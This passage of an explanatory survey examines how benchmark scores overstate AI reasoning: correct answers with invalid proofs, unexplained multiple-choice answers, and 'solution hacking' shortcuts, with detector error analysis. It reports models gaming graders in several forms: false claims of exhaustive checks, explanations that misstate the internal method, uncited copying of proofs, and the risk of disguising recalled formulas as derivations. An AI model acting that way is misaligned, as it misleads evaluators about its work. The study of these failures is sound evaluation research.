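On the negated question, the models' verdicts separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.665. The adjusted predictor reached 0.802, almost matching a predictor trained on the negated question itself. Across the four reworded versions, AUROC fell by 0.127 for the verdicts but only 0.024 for the predictor. The models apparently assessed the answers much as before but failed to express that assessment in the required words.

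The models were fairly small (7 to 14 billion parameters in the main experiments), and a predictor can find information that the model never uses. Jang and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by showing that changing the activations in the predictor's direction shifted the verdicts as expected. So a pass/fail score on awkwardly worded items can understate what a model has worked out, even while answer bias inflates its score on others.

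### Finding the actual fault

Balanced accuracy and paired items prevent a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer, but they still reward any other method that produces the right verdicts. In the flawed proof whose fourth line divides by a quantity that could be zero, a model might object to the third line, which is valid. It would correctly answer "no", and the verdict wouldn't reveal the mistake.

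*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for research on AI oversight, where a person or a trusted model judges a stronger system's work. Most studies check whether the judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution. If the judge rejects flawed solutions without finding the real flaw, that success may not carry over to harder problems.

Experts recorded the errors in a collection of long solutions and arguments from medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammar. A model acting as judge earned one mark for correctly saying whether a solution was flawed, and a separate mark for describing the same error as the experts. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at saying whether a solution was flawed, but much worse at describing the error.

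Human experts showed the same gap in some subjects. The table gives their results on flawed material only, so both columns cover the same items.

| Flawed material | Recognized as flawed | Recorded error identified |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments with a wrong conclusion about a program | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 81.6% | 58.7% |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery | 89.7% | 84.6% |
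| Sentences in arguments about Lojban grammar | 86.7% | 86.7% |

A Lojban sentence usually either breaks a definite rule or doesn't, which may be why judges that recognized an error also tended to name it correctly. In other tasks, a judge might describe the recorded error differently or find another real one, and this scoring method would count either answer as a failure. Recchia and colleagues suggest that such inconsistent descriptions explain part of the gap between recognizing and naming errors in programs.

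In software, the cause matters at least as much as the verdict. A programmer who is told that code is faulty or has a security vulnerability can't repair it if the stated cause is wrong. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 explain why 648 short programs did or didn't solve their assigned problems. In 323 cases, the verdict was right but experts found something wrong with the explanation.

Half of the explanations were faulty, which shows that a correct label on a program can easily come with a wrong account of the cause. It doesn't follow that half of GPT-4's correct verdicts would be lucky in normal use, because the researchers chose programs with bugs that GPT-4 had missed and often told it which conclusion to argue for.

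When experts reviewed flawed arguments about programs, they identified the recorded error only 26.4% of the time if the conclusion was right, compared with 59.6% if it was wrong. A grader who knows that a verdict is right may therefore miss much of the unsound reasoning behind it.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, use a program instead of a grader's judgment to check models' work. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them or fill in missing parts. Most of the proofs use a logical notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt. The program allows small errors of form and finds the first substantive error. ProofGrid therefore treats a reason as missing when a step of the proof fails, even if the surrounding explanation sounds sensible.

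Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote proofs containing a false step that they would reject if shown it on its own. On a yes/no question about that step, the model would get credit for understanding a rule that it breaks when writing a proof. They also found explanations that contradicted themselves and verdicts that changed partway through a response. A score based only on the last line of a response doesn't reflect any of these problems.

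OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly got 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition marked by final answers, but only 6% on one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks. OpenAI's o3 got 22% on the same task. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on final answers and still write very poor formal proofs. We can't tell from these scores how many of o4-mini's competition answers were lucky, because the competition and ProofGrid differ in content as well as in marking.

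### Explaining a multiple-choice answer

On multiple-choice tests, researchers can ask models to explain their answers and take away the mark if the explanation is inadequate. Zhang and Nguyen, in *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, did this at Amazon Web Services (AWS) with 21 models, using 448 GPQA science questions and 500 questions about AWS's cloud services. For each correct answer, a Claude model compared the explanation with the official solution. Explanations of calculations had to include the right main steps. On conceptual questions, the tested model also had to explain why important wrong options were wrong, if the official solution did so.

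One question asked how many oxygen atoms are in the main product of a chemical reaction. The product is cyclohexanone, but a model identified it as methyl cyclopentanone. Both have one oxygen atom, so the model chose the right option. In other cases, a model calculated a number that wasn't among the options and picked the closest one.

The table compares three ways of scoring the GPQA answers. The middle column corrects for guessing, using a chance rate of one quarter.

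| Model | Correct answers | Corrected for guessing | Correct answer and adequate explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 48.9% | 31.9% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.9% | 31.9% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.4% | 20.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral Small | 27.5% | 3.3% | 13.4% |

For 15 of the 21 models, the last two scores are within three points. This is surprisingly close, since one comes from simple algebra and the other from reading explanations. It is some evidence that the correction gives a reasonable estimate of the total number of lucky answers on a hard four-option test. The agreement could still be partly a coincidence, because the grader may have rejected thin explanations for answers that weren't guesses and accepted plausible explanations for answers that were.

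Llama 3.3 70B is one of the exceptions. It chose as many right answers as Claude Opus 3, so it has the same corrected score, but its explanations failed much more often.

On the AWS questions, scores often fell by more than blind guessing could explain. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 70.4% to 25.0%, and guessing among four options would account for only about 10 points of that drop. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 83.8% to 74.4%. Zhang and Nguyen found that some models misunderstood the technology and others couldn't explain why the remaining options were wrong. But someone can have good grounds for choosing one option without being able to refute all the others, so the stricter score probably counts some well-founded answers as failures.

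### Reasons that can be heard

A verdict can also lack the right reason because the model ignores the evidence in the question. *SEABED* (Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recordings of Indonesian, Thai and Malay speech. Some questions asked which dialects the speakers were using. Others used sentences with two possible meanings, where pauses and stress showed which one the speaker intended.

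They then had Claude Opus 4.8 examine the stated reasoning of three models on 543 questions each. A correct answer counted as a lucky guess if the model's reasoning supported a different answer, or if the model cited nothing in the audio to support its answer, for example because it gave only a stock phrase or eliminated options without evidence. Lucky guesses made up 15.1% of all correct answers. The share was 8.7% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, 15.0% for OpenAI's GPT-Audio 1.5 and 26.1% for MERaLiON-3-10B, a smaller model specialized for the region.

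Of the correct answers about dialects, 65.8% were lucky in this sense, including 19 of GPT-Audio's 21. People can often recognize an accent without being able to say which sounds they recognized it by, and a model that did the same would count as guessing. But GPT-Audio was more likely actually guessing, because it got only about a fifth of the dialect questions right on the full benchmark.

On the ambiguous sentences, the audit may have made the opposite error and counted too many answers as supported by the audio. Claude labeled all of Gemini's correct answers as supported, but it worked from transcripts and information about the recordings, which included the intended meaning. If a model guessed the right meaning and then invented a suitable pause, its explanation would have matched that information. The researchers checked only a small random sample of Claude's labels themselves, and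 they caution that well-grounded reasoning doesn't prove that the audio caused the answer.

Rajgarhia and colleagues classed 15.1% of correct answers as lucky, but that share depends on their definition. They didn't count a further 9.2% of correct answers, which cited some real evidence from the audio but also made unsupported claims. Including these would raise the lucky share to 24.3%.

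## Correct answers with invalid proofs in mathematics

Correcting for guessing barely changes scores on contest problems whose answers could be any number or formula. To find out how often models reach the right answers to such problems through unsound arguments, researchers have asked people with competition experience to read the solutions step by step.

### Half of the correct answers

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) introduces a dataset called MathOlympiadEval. Its problems come from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, the International Mathematical Olympiad, and NVIDIA's OpenMathReasoning collection. Two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions. Mathematics graduate students judged whether every step followed from the problem and earlier steps, and a different student reviewed the judgment in each of three rounds.

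Of the 204 problems, 58 ask for a proof and 146 ask for an answer. The table covers the 146.

| Source | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning | Sound share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 | 57.7% |
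| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 49.6% |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly but reasoned soundly on only 39.7%, so the score overstated sound reasoning by 40 points. The whole gap came from 59 correct answers with unsound reasoning, since no wrong answer had sound reasoning.

These samples are small. With 117 correct answers, the 95% interval for the share with sound reasoning runs from about 41% to 59%, and zero out of 13 is compatible with a true rate as high as 25%. The figures also pool the two models. Guo and colleagues write that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions were flawed, but their table gives 57.7% as the share of correct answers with sound reasoning. They attribute the gap between correct answers and sound reasoning to training that rewards only final answers, though they tested no model trained differently.

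### Four flawed solutions

The graduate students sorted the flawed solutions into five types: "solution by guess", circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities, calculation errors and other logical fallacies. Logical fallacies made up 59.8% of the flawed solutions and guesses 34.1%. "Guess" here covers any solution that generalizes from a few examples, relies on an unproven pattern or makes some other non-deductive leap.

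One problem asks for all whole numbers n for which (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) is a perfect square. The model tried every n from 0 to 6, made some inconclusive remarks about common factors, and concluded that only n = 0 works. The answer is correct, but the solution does not rule out larger values, such as n = 50.

A worse case involves a triangle with one unknown side, x, that must be longer than 5. The model reduced the quantity it had to find to 5(x − 3)/(x − 5), then stated that this equals 3, the right answer. The fraction equals 3 only when x = 0, which contradicts the condition on x, so the model did not get 3 from the algebra it wrote.

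Another problem asks how large the largest root, m, of a polynomial can be if its five roots are real, sum to 0, and have squares that sum to 20. The model assumed that the other four roots were all equal, which gives m = 4. This is correct, and a complete proof needs only one more line. The other four roots sum to −m, so their squares sum to at least m²/4. Those squares also sum to 20 − m², so m² can't exceed 16. The model noted only that 20 − m² can't be negative, which allows m up to 4.47, and asserted without calculation that m couldn't exceed 4.

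The students were also strict about slips that made no difference. In one problem, an office changes its password every week, and the task is to find the probability that it uses password A in week 7. The model correctly related each week's probability to the previous week's, worked through the weeks, and got the correct answer, 61/243. It then checked the result with a general formula and made two sign errors that cancelled out. The students marked the solution as unsound, although the main calculation was valid and the check was unnecessary.

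All four solutions count equally as false positives, whether among the 59 or others like them, even though the password answer had adequate grounds and the triangle answer did not. The 49.6% figure therefore understates how often the models had good reasons for a correct answer, but Guo and colleagues don't report how many cases resemble the password problem.

### The Open Proof Corpus

A larger study found a much smaller gap for at least one model. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, recruited 13 judges who had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. The judges graded 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems by six models, and found 43% of the proofs correct. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. If judges err independently, each with probability p, then

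0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives p ≈ 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so the corpus probably contains slightly more invalid proofs than the judges recorded.

The researchers compared answers with proofs on 112 problems from four American contests that grade only the final answer. They kept only solutions with a correct answer, asking the model again if necessary, and the judges then checked the reasoning. Multiplying the share of these solutions with valid proofs by the model's usual accuracy gives an estimate of how often it gets both the answer and the proof right.

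OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct answers about equally often. When the proof also had to be valid, Gemini's score fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, leaving o3 at 59.5%. Dekoninck and colleagues don't state whether these drops are in percentage points or relative to the original scores.

These drops are most likely in percentage points. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (Henkel, 2025) reproduces the models' average final-answer scores on the same four contests as 87.6% for o3 and 86.2% for Gemini. o3's fall from 87.6% to 59.5% is 28 points, which fits "almost 30%", while the proportional fall is 32%, which doesn't. The comparison is inexact because those averages cover the full contests and come from o3's high-effort setting, while the corpus used default settings and 112 of the problems. For Gemini, the two readings differ by only about a point.

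If the reported figures are read as percentage points, about 68% of o3's correct answers came with a valid proof (59.5/87.6), compared with about 91% of Gemini's (78.2/86.2). Judged only on final answers, the two models look about equal.

In each of the four contests, at least one model gave valid proofs for 92.6% or more of its correct answers, and in the contest run by Brown University, one model's proofs were all valid. So a high final-answer score can include almost no false positives, even in competition mathematics.

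### Harder problems and stricter marking

Other studies from 2025 reported far lower scores for proofs, but they don't all measure the same thing. *Proof or Bluff?*, which shares several researchers with the Open Proof Corpus, reports expert grades for models' proofs on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks, and every other model in the original comparison earned less than 5%. A few months later, Henkel put the leading models at around 30%.

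Gemini scored 87.5% on the AIME, the final-answer contest students take to qualify for the USAMO. As with o4-mini's results on ProofGrid, the drop to 25% or 30% on the USAMO doesn't measure how many of the correct AIME answers were poorly reasoned, because the problems changed along with the marking. Henkel points out that USAMO problems are much harder.

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced IneqMath, a benchmark that scores both answers and reasoning on the same problems. Models must find the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, and AI judges check their steps. OpenAI's o1 solved fewer than 10% of the problems when both its answer and its reasoning had to pass. The largest drop for any model, compared with scoring answers alone, was 65.5 points.

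Inequality problems may be especially easy to answer without a proof. One problem in MathOlympiadEval is to find the largest constant k for which an inequality holds for all permitted values of a, b and c. The model tried a = b = c = 1, which put no limit on k, and then a = b = 2 with c = 0, which showed that k can't exceed (√13 − 3)/2. After one more trial, it gave that number as the answer. It was right, because the extreme case of such an inequality often occurs when the variables are equal or one of them is zero. But the model had proved only that k can't be larger. It hadn't shown that the inequality always holds for this k, which is usually the difficult part.

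The table compares the results for which a share of correct answers is available. The two corpus figures are estimates based on the scores above.

| Solutions | Correct answers with valid reasoning | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, IMO (Guo and colleagues) | 0% (0 of 13) | Every step must follow |
| DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, other sources (Guo and colleagues) | 56% (58 of 104) | Every step must follow |
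| o3, four answer-only contests (Dekoninck and colleagues) | about 68% | At least 5 of 7 marks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, four answer-only contests (Dekoninck and colleagues) | about 91% | At least 5 of 7 marks |

The last two rows are the best-controlled comparison in the table. Their problems, judges and instructions were the same, so the difference between them must come mainly from the models.

Among the 112 final-answer problems, Dekoninck and colleagues also found that harder problems had a higher proportion of invalid proofs, and that geometry had the highest proportion of the four main subjects. The type of contest may affect the proportion too. Setters of answer-only contests have to choose problems whose answers are hard to guess, but IMO setters don't, because the markers read the whole proof and a bare answer earns little. A contestant can often guess the answer to "find all functions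 such that..." by trying a few simple functions. This would help explain how the models got 13 IMO answers right without a valid proof for any of them.

The marking standards also differed. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus accepted any proof that would earn at least five of the usual seven olympiad marks, so a proof could pass with a small arithmetic slip or an easily repaired omission. These judges would probably have passed the password solution. Guo and colleagues' students rejected a solution for any faulty step.

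The models also had different instructions. Models in the corpus had to write a full proof even when the problem asked only for a number, while the MathOlympiadEval prompts asked for the answer and a detailed solution path. A model that isn't asked for a proof may well write something closer to a worked example.

These studies changed several factors at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributes. A figure such as "half of correct answers are unsound" therefore describes two models under one strict rule, and we shouldn't apply it to mathematical benchmarks in general.

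### Incomplete proofs and guesses

Someone could object that an invalid proof shows only that the model didn't write everything down, and that these studies mistake this for guessing. Mathematicians leave out steps they consider routine. A reasoning model may also work out a step in its hidden chain of thought and omit it from the solution that the judges see.

The objection has some force against MathOlympiadEval, but Dekoninck and colleagues anticipated it. In their prompt, they asked for "a proof, not a proof outline" and warned that judges would assume a model couldn't explain any step it left unexplained. They also told models not to skip computations and to say when they were unsure of a step. The judges applied the same rule but forgave omissions that took little reasoning to fill. If a model wrongly called a step trivial, they treated it as a step the model didn't know.

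The places where the proofs broke down also suggest gaps in the reasoning, not just in the write-up. In over 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist, often in proofs unrelated to geometry and always where it seemed stuck. Grok 3 mini "confirmed" a general claim about triangles by calculating a few examples, and attributed the mismatches to rounding errors. In the polynomial problem from MathOlympiadEval, a model that had the missing line would have had no reason to give the weaker limit of 4.47 instead.

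Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the corpus, the researchers found 114 in which the model wrote that it couldn't solve the problem. All but five of these came from o3. Such a statement is more useful to a reader than a confident false proof, but it shows that the solution isn't a complete argument in abbreviated form.

This reply is persuasive for most of the invalid proofs but doesn't settle every case. The judges' rule is a presumption, and o3 may be worse than Gemini at following an instruction to write out every step. A more direct test would be to ask the model for the missing step and grade what it writes.

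The objection is right that an invalid proof isn't the same as a lucky guess. A model that has checked seven values of n has some evidence for its answer, and in contest problems a pattern that holds for small cases usually continues. The share of correct answers with invalid proofs is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on lucky guesses. These answers still count against any claim that the model can prove mathematical results.

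### Proof-writing in 2026

All of these percentages describe models from 2025, when proof-writing was already improving quickly. At the IMO that July, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.55%, but Google's more powerful Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

To test AI models on research mathematics, a project called First Proof collected ten questions that researchers had solved in their own work but not yet published, so no model could have seen the answers. In the second round, whose results came out in June 2026, four AI systems worked on the questions without human help, and 30 mathematicians vetted the proofs. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system solved six of the ten problems and that three were not solved by any system.

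Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the top system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, scored six or seven. It used ChatGPT along with a "council" of other models that it could consult when stuck. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five right on its own. The graders passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, the standard that journals call "accept with minor revisions", and some proofs were borderline.

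A model can't pass this kind of test by guessing a final answer, because graders mark the proof. Six out of ten is therefore much stronger evidence of mathematical reasoning than a similar score on an answer-only contest. It is also a conservative estimate of what AI could do at the time, since the rules excluded unreleased models and OpenAI was the only large company to take part.

Castelvecchi reports that the systems still made things up, even when told to check their references. Several solved one problem by adapting a published proof of a similar result without citing it, in places copying its wording line by line. Such a proof can be valid even when it is unclear how much of the reasoning was the model's own.

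First Proof can't show whether the gap between answers and proofs has closed, because it has no separate score for answers. A newer benchmark, ProofRank, checks both. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) gave 382 competition problems with known answers to models as recent as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A solution counts as correct only if the answer is right and an AI grader finds the argument complete. The researchers added the grader to remove "incomplete or lucky solutions". They compared this filter with GPT-5.4's verdicts on the full proofs for 200 solutions and resolved the disagreements by hand, which showed that the filter was right 93.5% of the time. They also found that when models fail to solve a problem, they often write proofs that look elegant but are incorrect.

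## Reaching the answer by search, pattern or recall

Models sometimes reach an answer by a shortcut, such as testing seven values of n and then stating a general result. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often such shortcuts earn credit on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call this *solution hacking*.

### Definition and types

They define a solution as a hack if its final answer is correct but an essential step uses a shortcut instead of the ability that the problem tests. A solution that differs from the official one isn't necessarily a hack, because a problem may have several methods that experts would accept.

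Ren and colleagues apply the definition through three tests. The first, *targeted crux*, is whether the shortcut replaces a step that the problem is meant to test, so guessing an incidental value doesn't count. The second, *capability bypass*, is whether the strategy avoids the tested ability or just uses it in another way. The third, *derivational support*, is whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

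The same technique can therefore be a hack in one solution and legitimate in another. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a metal salt. It derived an equation from the data, then tried iron, checked every stated condition and used the equation to exclude the rival metals. The researchers consider this clean. In a similar problem, a model recalled thallium sulfate from memory, confirmed that it is 81% metal by mass, and stopped. This is a hack because the model never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out.

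The table gives the five types of shortcut and a residual category, with each one's share of the flagged solutions in each subject.

| Shortcut | Example | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Homing in on a root by repeated calculation | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration | Trying candidates until one fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Pattern guessing | Inferring a general formula from a sequence's first few terms | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
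| Formula guessing | Asserting a formula after checking three small cases | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing | Recalling a compound and checking one property | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | Dropping a stated condition and solving an easier problem | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

These shares are rough. An earlier version of the automatic grader matched an expert's choice of type for only 48% of the solutions that both had flagged.

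Outside mathematics, most of the shortcuts involve recall. One physics problem asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length. A solver should derive the shape from the law of elasticity. A model got stuck on the tension and decided to use a "known fact" instead, writing, "I've seen this." It correctly remembered that the shape is a parabola, then wrote a two-line justification for that answer.

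### Rates for eleven models

Eleven models wrote 3,528 solutions to contest problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very hard expert-level questions. Their instructions were to reason step by step, with no mention of shortcuts.

To build a detector, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions as hacks or clean, with one expert per solution. They used 180 of these to refine the instructions for AI judges and kept 120 for testing. The detector takes a majority vote of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. If one of these models wrote the solution, only the other two vote, and both must call it a hack for the detector to flag it. The detector agreed with the experts on about 75% of the labelled solutions.

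The judges see the problem and the solution but not the answer key, so they also flag solutions with wrong answers, which aren't hacks under the definition. To measure the effect on scores, Ren and colleagues use *derivation-adjusted accuracy*, the share of all solutions that are both correct and not flagged. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, and the detector flagged 21.0% of those correct answers. Its derivation-adjusted accuracy is therefore

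48.1% × (1 − 0.210) = 38.0%

The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Accuracy | Flagged, all solutions | Flagged, correct answers | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
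| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy but comes third after the adjustment, behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because Gemini is one of the three judges and an answer is flagged only if all three agree. The flagged share of correct answers ranges from 8.2% to 44.1%, but the highest figure is for GPT-4.1, an older model the researchers included as a deliberately weak reference. The next highest is 28.8%, for DeepSeek-V3.2.

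The detector flagged solutions more often on harder problems, from 2.2% on easy textbook problems to 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on HLE. These rates include wrong answers, so they don't show what share of correct answers were hacks. The rate for easy problems also comes only from strong models, while the other two pool all eleven models. With only the newest version of each model family, the rates still rise, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

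Newer versions of a model usually took fewer shortcuts. To compare versions fairly, the researchers gave each model family a single judge from outside it and used the same set of problems throughout. The flagged rate fell from 49.5% (GPT-5.1) to 39.1% (5.2) and 37.0% (5.4), and from 20.7% (Gemini Pro 2.5) to 14.9% (3) and 13.4% (3.1). For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% (4.5) to 43.2% (4.6) and 20.4% (4.7), then rose to 35.2% (4.8). Opus 4.8 was also less accurate than 4.7. It did worse than 4.7 under every judge the researchers tried, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the increase. The rates aren't comparable between families, which had different judges.

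### Forbidding shortcuts

Ren and colleagues then told three of the models not to use shortcuts. They wrote four versions of this instruction, all of which let the model abstain by saying that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. One version listed the banned shortcuts. Another gave no credit unless the reasoning proved that the answer was the only possible one. A third required a derivation but allowed an exhaustive search where the problem needed one. The strictest required the model to name its method in advance and label each key step as derived or guessed.

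| Instruction | Accuracy | Flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Search allowed where needed | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| List of banned shortcuts | 38.3% | 10.5% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Prove the answer is the only one | 37.6% | 9.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Name the method in advance | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Ren and colleagues argue that banning shortcuts would have raised derivation-adjusted accuracy if the models had been able to derive the hacked answers. This accuracy hardly changed under the three milder instructions, and the models abstained instead. They conclude that much of the lost score never reflected an ability to derive the answers.

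The strictest instruction gives weaker support for this than the others. It lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, but only 4.8 of those came from correct answers with flagged solutions, which fell from 6.8% to 2.0%. The other 3.4 points came from correct answers that the detector had not flagged. Most of that loss came from Claude Opus 4.7, whose derivation-adjusted accuracy dropped from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's barely changed. The instruction apparently made Claude give up on problems it could solve. The version that allows search is better evidence because it removed about a third of the credit for flagged solutions without lowering derivation-adjusted accuracy.

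Asking models to prove that their answer was the only one raised derivation-adjusted accuracy on contest mathematics from 51.9% to 56.2%. Some models evidently could have derived the answer without being asked but took a shortcut because the prompt allowed it. A shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a model can't derive the answer, and derivation-adjusted accuracy under an ordinary prompt can underestimate its ability to do so.

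The instructions also describe what the judges look for, so a model could learn to present a recalled formula as a derivation. Ren and colleagues added the option to abstain partly to reduce the incentive to do this. But the same detector measures the result, so we can't tell how much of the fall in flagged solutions comes from recalled formulas being better disguised.

### Are the rates lower bounds?

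Ren and colleagues describe all their flagged rates as conservative lower bounds, because their detector misses more hacks than it raises false alarms. On the labelled solutions, it missed 40 of 103 confirmed hacks (39%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%). But 35% of those solutions were hacks. Where hacks are rarer, the detector has fewer to miss and more clean solutions to flag by mistake, so the flagged rate could exceed the true rate.

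Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a general formula for the bias of an imperfect judge. If h is the true share of hacks, this detector should flag

0.61h + 0.17(1 − h)

This equals h when h = 0.17/(0.17 + 0.39), or about 30%. Below that, the detector would flag more solutions than there are hacks. If 10% were hacks, it would flag 21%, and if none were, it would still flag 17%.

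The detector flagged only 2.2% of the easy solutions, so its false alarm rate there must be far below 17%. Seven of the eleven models also had flagged rates between 5% and 12% in physics. Lee and colleagues use a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the formula for the true rate, h. The result is 26% on contest problems, 46% on HLE and minus 33% on easy problems. A negative rate is impossible, so the detector's error rates must differ between sets of problems.

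They probably also differ between the labelled sample and the full set of solutions. Hacks can be rare, so Ren and colleagues chose the 300 solutions to include many that their earlier grader, a single AI judge, had flagged. As a result, the clean solutions in the sample look more suspicious than usual, and the hacks are easier to recognize.

Physics shows how much this matters. The published rates imply that the earlier grader had flagged 28 of the 100 physics solutions in the sample, of which experts confirmed 15 as hacks. Among the 72 it had passed, experts found 12 more. It therefore wrongly flagged 13 of 73 clean solutions, or 18%, and missed 12 of 27 hacks, or 44%. But it flagged only about 13% of physics solutions in the main collection from the same three models. Reweighting the sample to match gives an estimated true rate of

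0.536 × 0.13 + 0.167 × 0.87 = 21.5%

Experts confirmed 0.536 of the flagged solutions, and 0.167 of the solutions the grader had passed were hacks. The false-alarm rate drops from 18% to 8%, and the miss rate rises from 44% to 68%. Both changes make the flagged rate more likely to be too low.

Ren and colleagues use this method to raise their estimates for the three models from 31% to 37% in mathematics, 13% to 22% in physics and 21% to 38% in chemistry. Putting the published average rates for each subject into the formula gives 33%, 22% and 33%. The increases in mathematics and chemistry are smaller than reported, but all three estimates still rise. For these three models on hard problems, the evidence therefore supports the lower-bound claim well for the earlier grader, and the claim probably holds for the final detector too.

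The claim is much less secure for easy problems and for the other eight models. The same calculation would class about 22% of the easy textbook solutions as hacks, which isn't believable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can also change with the model being judged. Fiedler measures a judge by J, the share of correct answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a random one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to two models made the better one look clearly worse.

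Correcting one model's results with error rates measured on other models multiplies any mismatch between those rates and the model's own by 1/J. If "hack" is treated as the correct label, Ren and colleagues' detector has a J of about 0.44, which more than doubles the error. Neither GPT-4.1 nor Kimi-K3 contributed to the labelled sample, so a corrected comparison between them could wrongly favour either one.

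Even a secure lower bound would depend on how strict the experts were. When the three AI judges separately graded another 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. Human experts may also vary in strictness, but nobody can measure by how much because each solution had only one expert.

Some shortcuts never appear in the written solution. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes research into how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined something like a lookup table for approximate sums with a more exact calculation, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. A judge who reads only the text would miss this shortcut. But Ren and colleagues define hacking by what the solution contains, so they mostly did not set out to count hidden shortcuts.

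### Six consecutive primes

Ren and colleagues' main mathematical example fits their definition poorly. The problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model calculated the sixth root of N, about 200,162, and reasoned that the primes must lie near it. It then checked which odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 were prime and multiplied sets of candidates until one set gave N.

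Ren and colleagues classify this as numerical search and argue that it fails all three tests, partly because the model verified only that its candidate matched the product. That check is sufficient because every whole number has only one factorization into primes, so no other set of primes multiplies to N. The solution therefore has derivational support. The researchers themselves accept testing candidates when it is the usual method and "the check is conclusive".

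The other two tests depend on what the problem was meant to measure. Ren and colleagues mention an intended number-theoretic derivation but don't describe one. Searching near the sixth root of the product is the natural approach, since six consecutive primes can't all be larger than that root, or all smaller. At this size, about one number in 12 is prime, so the model's range would contain only around six primes. If whoever wrote the problem had a cleverer method in mind, the model didn't use it, but its answer still wasn't a lucky guess.

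A search proves an answer only if the model actually carries it out. In another solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, although it equals 23² × 1867. The expert found the error by doing the arithmetic, but the automatic grader had accepted the claim.

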